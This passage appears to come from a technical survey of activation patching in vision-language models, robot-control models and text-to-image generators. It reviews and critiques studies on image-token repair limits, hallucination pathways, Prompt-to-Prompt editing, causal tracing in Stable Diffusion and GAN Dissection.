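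The study also found that the gap between the two colours' final-layer logits predicted each model's success rate, while the distance between activations did not. The first result is nearly true by definition, since the study counts a success when the picture's colour has the higher final-layer logit.

In a practical test, the researchers added the average difference between wrong-colour and ordinary pictures to every token, or adjusted selected sparse autoencoder features. Accuracy rose modestly, by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points at the best layer for each of three models. In InternVL2, the best layer was layer 3. At the layer where the picture's colour normally overtakes the usual colour, the same methods raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Changing the image information seems to work best before it reaches the text tokens.

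### How long the image tokens matter

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this change across the layers of seven models. They damaged photographs with enough blur, noise or low light to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. They then selected the images for which a model answered correctly with the clean version and incorrectly with the damaged one. The two versions show the same scene, so every image token in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

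At each tested layer, they restored all the image tokens from the clean run and recorded how often the right answer returned. Let $R(\ell)$ be the share of answers repaired at layer $\ell$, and $R(\text{in})$ the share repaired by patching the vectors that enter the connector. The repair limit is the first layer where

$$\frac{R(\ell)}{R(\text{in})} < 0.5$$

They repeated the sweep with the text tokens instead. These are the results for MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The decimals come from interpolating between layers:

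| Model | Layers in language model | Text tokens repair half from | Image tokens repair half until |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

At the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens repaired 92% to 100% of the answers, and restoring the text tokens repaired 1% to 3%. At the last layer tested, restoring the image tokens repaired 0% to 2%, and restoring the text tokens repaired 99% to 100%. The change happened between about a third and just over halfway through the language model.

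The limit hardly varied with the kind of damage. Within one model, the limits for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.4 layers on MMBench and 1.1 layers on GQA, a second set of questions. The type of question made a difference for one model, Gemma, whose limit was about four layers earlier on GQA. The similar limits across kinds of damage suggest that the limit depends on when information from the image reaches the text tokens, rather than on how the model handles a particular kind of damage. However, all the damage was artificial and of similar strength.

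Bhutani and colleagues also point out that two patching experiments can be the same experiment. Pasting damaged image tokens into the clean run gives the model damaged image tokens and clean text tokens. Pasting clean text tokens into the damaged run gives it the same mixture. A disrupting patch on the image is therefore equivalent to a restoring patch on the text, and running both adds no evidence because the results must be the same.

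In every model, patching the text tokens began to repair half of the answers before patching the image tokens stopped doing so. Bhutani and colleagues call the layers in between a redundancy band, where patching either group is enough. The band describes the whole set of images, and any single image may behave differently. If each patch repairs 60% of the answers at some layer, as few as 20% of the answers may be repaired by both.

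Probes could again decode information from late image tokens that had almost no effect on the answer. At the deepest layer tested, probes were 79% to 89% as accurate on the damaged image's tokens as on clean images, but restoring those tokens repaired at most 1.2% of the answers.

An experiment that needs less compute can roughly predict the repair limit for a new model. Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image tokens of a clean photograph with those of a plain grey image, and found the layer after which this replacement preserved half of the answers that depended on the image. With an offset estimated from six models, this layer predicted the repair limit of the seventh with an average error of 1.5 layers. Assuming every model has its limit at the same relative depth gave an average error of 3.7 layers. The comparison covers only seven models, and a stricter threshold on GQA removed the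 advantage.

### A disagreement between the two studies

These limits are hard to reconcile with the blue-banana results. *Arbitration Failure* lists layer 12 for LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 for Qwen2-VL, both past the repair limits in the table above. Bhutani and colleagues tested the same two layers in a side experiment. They cleaned up noisy photographs with Restormer, an image restoration network, and patched the image tokens from the cleaned photographs into the noisy run. In LLaVA-1.5, this repaired 39% of the answers at layer 8 and 0% at layer 12. In Qwen2-VL, it repaired 69% at layer 10 and 9% at layer 18. Yet in the banana experiment, patching image tokens at those later layers flipped 77% of the answers in LLaVA-1.5 and 57% in Qwen2-VL, while patching text tokens flipped almost none.

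The type of question could explain part of the difference. MMBench requires a letter as the answer, so the model must compare the picture with several options first. When the model only has to name a colour, the final text position might take information directly from the image tokens, and at a later layer. The two studies may also number layers differently or count different positions as text. Patching the same model at each layer on both kinds of question would show which explanation is right.

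The disagreement matters for the claim in *Arbitration Failure* that last-token patching fails in VLMs because visual information is spread over many tokens. The information is spread out in the early layers, but a last-token patch must work at some later layer, and the study tried it at only one layer per model. A sweep over layers is needed to find where it begins to work.

### Changing the question instead of the image

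*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* includes such a sweep, and last-token patching works well in it. The main experiment keeps the image fixed and changes the question. The model receives an image of a blue strawberry and either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The researchers then patch the last token from one run into the other.

The five models did much worse on the second question. They answered it correctly more than 90% of the time when the strawberry was red, but only 18% to 56% of the time when it was blue, usually because they gave the colour in the picture. For each model, the researchers analysed only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467. The results therefore describe how a model ignores the picture when it succeeds in doing so, but don't cover the more common case in which it fails.

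Patching attention heads one at a time identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in each model as having a large effect, most of them in the second half of the network. The researchers divided these into "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards that of the source run, and "suppressing" heads, which moved it away. Setting all the promoting heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture. The researchers concluded that the models answer from the picture by default and need these heads to give the usual colour instead.

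Some of the heads are late in the network and write the answer directly, while earlier ones seem to route information. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads attended less to the image when the question was about the usual colour, but in PaliGemma they attended to it about equally for both questions.

This design can show where the question changes how the model uses an image it has already processed, but not how the model recognises blue. The image encoder never receives the question, so its activations are identical in both runs, and patching them would change nothing. The same is true of image tokens in any language model that places them before the question and allows attention only to earlier tokens. The recovery score at those positions would therefore be zero, even though the model could not detect the strawberry without them.

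Keeping the image fixed helps for that purpose because it avoids background differences between photographs, traces of editing and the need to match positions. However, the two questions differ in wording as well as in the source of knowledge they call for, so a head could respond to the word "usually" without having any particular role in resolving a conflict with the picture.

The researchers also ran the opposite comparison, keeping the question the same and changing the strawberry from red to blue. Last-token patching again worked in the second half of the network, which contradicts the broad claim that it fails for visual information. It selected a partly different set of heads, and setting the promoting ones to zero had these effects:

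| Model | Answers changed: colour in the picture | Answers changed: usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 40.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32.1% | 3.8% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 17.4% | 35.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 1.8% | 25.7% |

The paper treats this as support for its conclusion, since even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment. But in three of the five models the asymmetry reversed, and the heads mattered more for reporting the colour in the picture than for recalling the usual colour. The kind of answer affected can therefore depend on whether the heads were chosen for their response to the question or to the image. Reporting a colour may also depend on particular heads, though apparently with more redundancy.

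The heads from the main experiment generalise beyond colour. Repeating the search on a small set of unusual scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, recovered most of the same promoting heads. Removing the newly selected group changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on general knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture. There were only 17 to 33 examples per model, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

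### Noise and imagined objects

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses Gaussian noise, as Palit and colleagues did with BLIP, instead of carefully altered pictures like those in the blue banana studies. It investigates why models claim to see objects that aren't there. The researchers asked five VLMs yes-or-no questions about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, such as whether a picture contains a fork.

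They added noise to every image token as it entered the language model, then restored one attention or MLP layer at a time from the clean run. They assigned a layer to a "grounding pathway" if restoring it had a larger effect when the model's original answer was correct, and to a "hallucination pathway" if the effect was larger when the model had imagined an object. In LLaVA-1.6, 48 of the 64 attention and MLP layers belonged to one of these pathways.

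The experiment adds noise after the image encoder, so it can't find errors that arise in the encoder. It tests what the language model does with the encoder's output.

The researchers checked the noise by confirming that accuracy fell to about 50%, but this doesn't guarantee that the noise removed the behaviour under study. Half of the questions in such tests are about absent objects, so a model that always answers "no" also scores 50%. On those questions the noisy run would already be correct, and patching would have nothing to restore. It is plausible that the models defaulted to "no", because when the researchers switched off the whole grounding pathway, four of the five models scored exactly 50% and never claimed to see an absent object. Reporting how often the noisy runs answered "yes" would show whether this happened.

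One of the paper's main findings also has a simpler explanation that needs to be ruled out. Restoring grounding layers raised the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong one when the model had originally been right, and lowered it when the model had reported an object that wasn't in the image. The paper calls this a polarity flip. But a restoring patch moves the output towards the clean run's answer, which is wrong when the model has reported an absent object. Any layer that carries the model's answer, right or wrong, would show the same flip. The paper gives much the same account of the mechanism, but also suggests that language habits have redirected what these layers represent.

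Two other tests added no noise. Applying the model's final output step to the intermediate layers gave results that matched the pathway labels in four of the five models. Scaling down the hallucination pathway, or its ten strongest layers in LLaVA-1.6, reduced the number of objects the models hallucinated, but scaling down random layers didn't help. The layers for both tests were selected using noise, but the effect of scaling them down doesn't depend on it.

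The paper describes a reduction of up to 76% in imagined objects at a cost of no more than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy combines two kinds of error, though. If half of the questions were about objects in the picture, as in the sample used to choose the settings, the published figures imply the share of real objects that each model still found:

| Model | Imagined objects, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Real objects found, before → after |
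|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 91.5% → 84.6% |

In every model, the loss of real objects was at least as large as the drop in imagined ones. The intervention mostly made the models answer "no" more often. The test on a second benchmark, AMBER, can't detect this because the study used only questions whose correct answer was "no". The selected layers clearly affect the answer, but they may promote "yes" in general rather than imagined objects.

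A controlled pair of images would make the experiment easier to interpret. A researcher could take a picture of a table without a fork, paint one in, and ask the same question about both versions, so that the correct answers are "no" and "yes". Patching between the two pictures would identify layers that respond to the fork. Comparing these layers with the ones selected by noise would show how much the original result depends on the corruption.

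### Gradients in place of exact patches

A VLM can have hundreds of image tokens at every layer, so attribution patching is an attractive shortcut. Bhutani and colleagues used it to rank the image tokens by how much restoring each one should help repair an answer, then restored the highest-ranked tokens with real patches. They counted how many tokens they had to restore to repair half as many answers as restoring every image token did. This experiment used five models and two further kinds of damage, image compression and reduced resolution.

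Four of the models have an image encoder. At an early stage of the encoder, the results were as follows:

| Model | Attribution patching | Size of the gradient alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6 | 25.3 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.2 | 11.1 | 150.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.4 | 45.2 | 199.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6 | 14.8 | 89.4 |

This is one of the few results here about the image encoder. Patching a small set of well-chosen tokens achieves much of the repair, and gradients can identify those tokens. But in two of the four models, the ranking was better when it ignored how much the patch would change each token than when it used the full formula. After the connector, attribution patching was best in all four models, needing 3.5 to 11.2 tokens. It was also best in an early language-model layer of Gemma 4, which has no image encoder, but it needed 22.2 tokens there.

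Most of the chosen tokens were not the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues described, although the two sets overlapped more than chance would predict. The researchers did not claim that the chosen tokens covered the relevant object, and *Where To Look?* also left that question open.

A ranking of tokens can be useful even if its estimates for individual tokens are inaccurate. It can place a good group near the top while getting the effect sizes wrong or missing other tokens that would have worked as well. In 25 of 320 curves, restoring more tokens repaired fewer answers at some point, which an estimate that adds up separate effects can't predict.

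In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimates with exact patches more directly, in models that control robots. These vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The two they studied, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, pass the output of a VLM to a second transformer, the action expert, which gradually turns random numbers into a sequence of movements. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action expert's residual stream.

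The output contains no words, so the study couldn't use a logit difference. It instead measured the squared error between the model's predicted change in movement and the one required by a recorded demonstration. The corrupted inputs kept the same camera images and changed only the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", using a more general noun, naming an object that wasn't in the scene or deleting the text.

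Attribution patching closely followed exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so testing the approximation on one model may not show whether it works on another. In GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives the instruction through separate cross-attention layers, and the largest effects appeared mainly in the early ones. In π0.5, the VLM and the action expert share attention, and the effects were spread over the earliest and some later layers. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between architecture and these patterns as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways.

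They also used the gradient estimates to choose which layers to test with exact patching, so they may have missed layers whose estimated effects were too low. The verification step of Kramár and colleagues has the same limitation.

Only the instruction changed in the π0.5 experiment, so the failure there concerns language and the control of movement, and it isn't evidence about how accurate the gradient estimates are for image tokens. It would be practical to measure that accuracy in an ordinary VLM. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so patching each one exactly at a single layer takes 576 runs per picture, and a few dozen pictures would be enough to compare the estimated effect of each token with its exact effect.

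## Patching in image generators

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a sentence. As with a language model, a researcher can change one word of the input, but then has to judge from a picture whether the patch worked.

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a network receives photographs with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector for each token, and the network uses these vectors through cross-attention at every step. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the network is a UNet, which shrinks the feature map, processes it and enlarges it again. Many newer models use a transformer instead.

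A researcher can patch:

- the state of one prompt token in the text encoder, which changes how the model reads the prompt
- a cross-attention map, which sets how much each part of the picture takes from each word, or the keys and values that the network computes from the words
- the output of any layer in the image network, at one step or at all of them

### Does the same noise keep the layout?

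This design makes patching easier than it is with photographs because the two runs can use prompts that differ in one word, such as "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake", and start from the same noise. The network then receives the same picture in both runs at the first step, so every position matches exactly. If the layout also stayed the same in later steps, the positions would keep matching for the whole run.

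Keeping the same starting noise usually doesn't preserve a picture's composition when the prompt changes. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) kept the noise fixed in Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, and changed "lemon" to "pumpkin" in a prompt for a cake. The new cake had a completely different shape. Even adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. A small difference at the first step changes the input to the second, so the two pictures can become more different as generation continues.

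Hertz and colleagues kept the layout by patching the cross-attention maps. Cross-attention computes

$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the picture, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The map $M$ determines where each word has an influence, and $V$ holds what the word contributes. They ran both prompts from the same noise and, at each step, pasted $M$ from the "lemon cake" run into the "pumpkin cake" run, but kept $V$ from the new prompt. The cake kept its shape, and the lemons in the background became pumpkins.

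The method has trouble when the new word needs a different layout. When "bicycle" was changed to "car", pasting the maps at every step made the model draw a bicycle again. The maps therefore carry an object's shape as well as its place. Pasting them only in the early steps, when the model settles the composition, let it draw a car. The method also can't move an object to another part of the picture. For prompts such as "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a cat to the right of a dog", a researcher would do better to patch the text encoder, where each position corresponds to a word.

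### The same operation for editing

Prompt-to-Prompt is activation patching used to edit images. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a group of editing methods that inject attention maps or values from one run into another. These methods aim to produce a good picture, so they need only one site where patching works. A researcher who wants to explain the model must also patch other sites and compare the effects.

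Hertz and colleagues made part of this comparison when they varied the number of steps. They give example pictures but no score, so their evidence supports the claim that attention maps control layout but doesn't measure how much other factors control it.

### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the noise-based patching method of Meng and colleagues to explain Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh" so that the picture lost the style. They then restored one layer of the UNet at every step and measured how well the new picture matched the original caption.

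They traced objects, styles, colours and actions, with 56 to 560 captions for each. They left out viewpoints and counts because the model often got these wrong even in the clean run.

Basu and colleagues scored each restored picture with CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. They ranked layers by this score alone because the corrupted picture is the same for every layer. They also asked people whether restored pictures matched the captions, for ten prompts per attribute, and used the answers to set a threshold for counting a layer as causal.

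A CLIP-Score for the whole caption can rise for the wrong reason, as can the similarity scores in *Where To Look?*. Here, it can rise because a patch improves the airplane in the image. Replacing the painter's name with "Monet" instead of adding noise would have been easy and would have provided a second caption whose score could be subtracted.

The causal layers in the UNet were spread out and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored actions, but most cross-attention layers had little effect.

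The style result does not clearly show where the model stores knowledge of style. The first self-attention layer comes before any cross-attention, so at the first step its output is identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Its output can differ only at later steps, when its input in the clean run is an unfinished image that already has some of Van Gogh's style. Restoring that output probably copies the style from the unfinished image. Late activations posed a similar problem earlier because they contain the results of previous layers, but here the activation also contains the results of previous steps.

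Another test by Basu and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the entire prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after the patched one. Restoring certain UNet layers still brought back the right object, so the activation was enough without the words. But that activation may have come from a picture that already contained the object. Patching one step at a time would help show when the information enters.

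### A single state in the text encoder

The result was much simpler in the text encoder. Patching restored the picture only at the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, and this was true for all four attributes. This may be because later tokens in the prompt receive information from the subject through successive layers, so a repair at one token has to come early to reach them.

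Basu and colleagues built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on this result. It changes the layer's output matrix $W$ so that one phrase produces the vector of another:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector that enters the matrix for the old phrase, $v_i$ is the output for the replacement phrase, and $W'$ is the original matrix. The second term keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods tested for comparison.

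An edit that removed the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the CLIP-Score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Making the same edit in the text encoder's other self-attention layers had no useful effect, which is good evidence that the chosen layer matters.

In 2024, however, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found no such state in two newer models, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF (*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). SDXL combines two CLIP text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model. The single state seems to be specific to models with one CLIP text encoder.

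### Changing the prompt for a few layers

The 2024 paper therefore used a different intervention, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt, such as one that asks for a painting without naming the artist, while the other layers receive the original. The researchers tried every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and chose the group that changed the attribute most. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three were enough to control style and five to control objects.

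This result and the 2023 finding that most cross-attention layers don't matter can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because the two experiments test different things. The 2023 experiment restored one layer while the others still received the corrupted prompt. LocoGen removed the artist's name from several layers while the others still received it. If a style needs several cross-attention layers together, as in the AND logic of the made-up cat classifier, restoring one will do nothing, but removing the name from a few can destroy the style.

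In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled the picture depended on the prompt. Layers starting at 6 controlled the picture of "The British Monarch", while layers starting at 12 controlled "The President of the United States". The layers that control one fact in this model therefore may not control another fact.

### Patching the words in a picture

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, studied an attribute that is easier to score, the writing on objects such as signs. The prompts in each pair differed only in the word to be written. They saved the text keys and values from the run with the new word and pasted them into the run with the old word, one layer at a time. In the simplest form of cross-attention, which SDXL uses, these keys and values depend only on the prompt, so they contain nothing from an unfinished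 picture and researchers don't need to match positions in the image.

In Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a transformer, each layer updates the prompt's vectors as well as the image's, so LocoGen's method of giving one layer a different prompt doesn't directly apply. Pasting in saved keys and values still works.

The researchers read the signs with optical character recognition (OCR) and scored the overlap between the letters found and the letters intended. They avoided multimodal OCR models, which tended to guess words from the scene even when the words weren't there. They then selected the layers that changed the writing most and left the rest of the picture similar. The recovery scores below are calculated from the published averages, with the old word's original score as an estimate of what the new word would get in a full run:

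| Model | Layers patched | Old word's score | New word's score | Recovery for new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 | 0.80 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 | 0.75 |
| SD3 | 1 of 24 | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 | 0.33 |

Unrelated words share letters, so the scores don't start near zero. In all three models, the patch removed most or all of the old word's advantage. But in SD3 it recovered only a third of the new word's score, so patching the selected layer disrupts the old word much more effectively than it produces the new one.

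Staniszewski and colleagues also copied keys and values from prompts that described a different scene. The writing in the image changed, but the scene stayed close to the original. This control shows that the selected layers mainly transfer the writing.

### Newer diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, 2025) extended the search to three transformer-based generators, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. They ranked each model's blocks by how much a word's tokens contributed to the image tokens, then replaced the text input of the highest-ranked blocks with a neutral version. For "the Batman walking through a desert", the neutral prompt was "a character walking through a desert".

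In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically required changing six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's required about twelve. In FLUX, the intervention removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more easily than animals. Zarei and colleagues infer that knowledge about animals is spread over more blocks.

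The ranking uses attention, and only the replacement tests causation. As with attribution patching, a block that matters but ranks low may go untested.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits of interpretable features through diffusion transformers that process image and text in separate streams. It tests the circuits by intervening on them and reports effects that changing a single feature didn't produce. The circuits also reproduce a known shift, in which the prompt drives the early denoising steps and the developing picture drives the later ones. Patching the same layer may therefore have different effects at different steps.

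### Inserting a door

Well before these experiments, researchers had placed objects in generated images by changing activations. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into a picture in one pass. Their method finds a set of channels that produces a class of object, such as doors, and turns those channels on or off at chosen positions in the feature map.

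To insert a door in a picture of a church, they set 20 of a layer's channels to their average values at places where doors appear. The values are averages over many pictures, so this is not quite activation patching. A segmentation network then labelled the pixels of the new picture. The causal effect of a set of channels $U$ on a class $c$ was

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

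where $s_c$ marks the pixels that belong to the class, and the two pictures have the channels on and off.

On a building, the same insertion could produce a door whose size, angle and material suited the wall, but in the sky or on a tree it produced nothing. Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near buildings, so these layers can suppress a door that doesn't fit.

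This is direct evidence that a patch can fail because of where it is placed, as with the dog's ear pasted into a hedge. If a researcher had tried the door channels only in the sky, the channels would have seemed to have no effect. The GAN experiment tried the same values at many positions, so it could distinguish channels that have no effect from channels patched in an unsuitable place.

Turning channels off also had uneven effects. In generated conference rooms, turning off 20 channels erased most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN learned to generate chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Alternatively, chairs might depend on more than 20 channels, in which case turning off more channels should erase them.

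### What a changed picture proves

A picture has no built-in score for "door" or "Van Gogh", so most of these studies use a second network to score it. That network can fail on the unusual pictures that patching may produce. Bau and colleagues found that a segmentation network detected sky and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older GAN. Zarei and colleagues used three measures: CLIP, a vision-language model that answered whether the concept was present, and a specialised measure of style. Agreement between different measures is more convincing than a high score from one, and people can also check a sample of the pictures.

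Even a correct score shows only that the patched activation controls the picture, not that the model stores its knowledge there. Basu and colleagues edited the text encoder so that "Eiffel Tower" produced the Taj Mahal, but prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, after they removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced it. The edits changed what the model drew in response to the names, but the UNet could still draw the tower and the style.

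In early versions of Stable Diffusion, changing the text encoder can remove an artist's style, and 2024 work by Basu and colleagues showed that changing a few cross-attention layers can too. It is more likely that both sites lie on the route from the artist's name to the picture, and that blocking the route at either point is enough, than that both sites store the style. A successful edit therefore does not establish where the style is stored.

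Prompts that suggest a concept without naming it would make a stricter test. A researcher could edit each candidate site to remove the Eiffel Tower, then prompt the model for the Paris skyline. If the tower disappeared from that image too, while other towers and the rest of Paris stayed intact, the site would be doing more than passing on information from the name.
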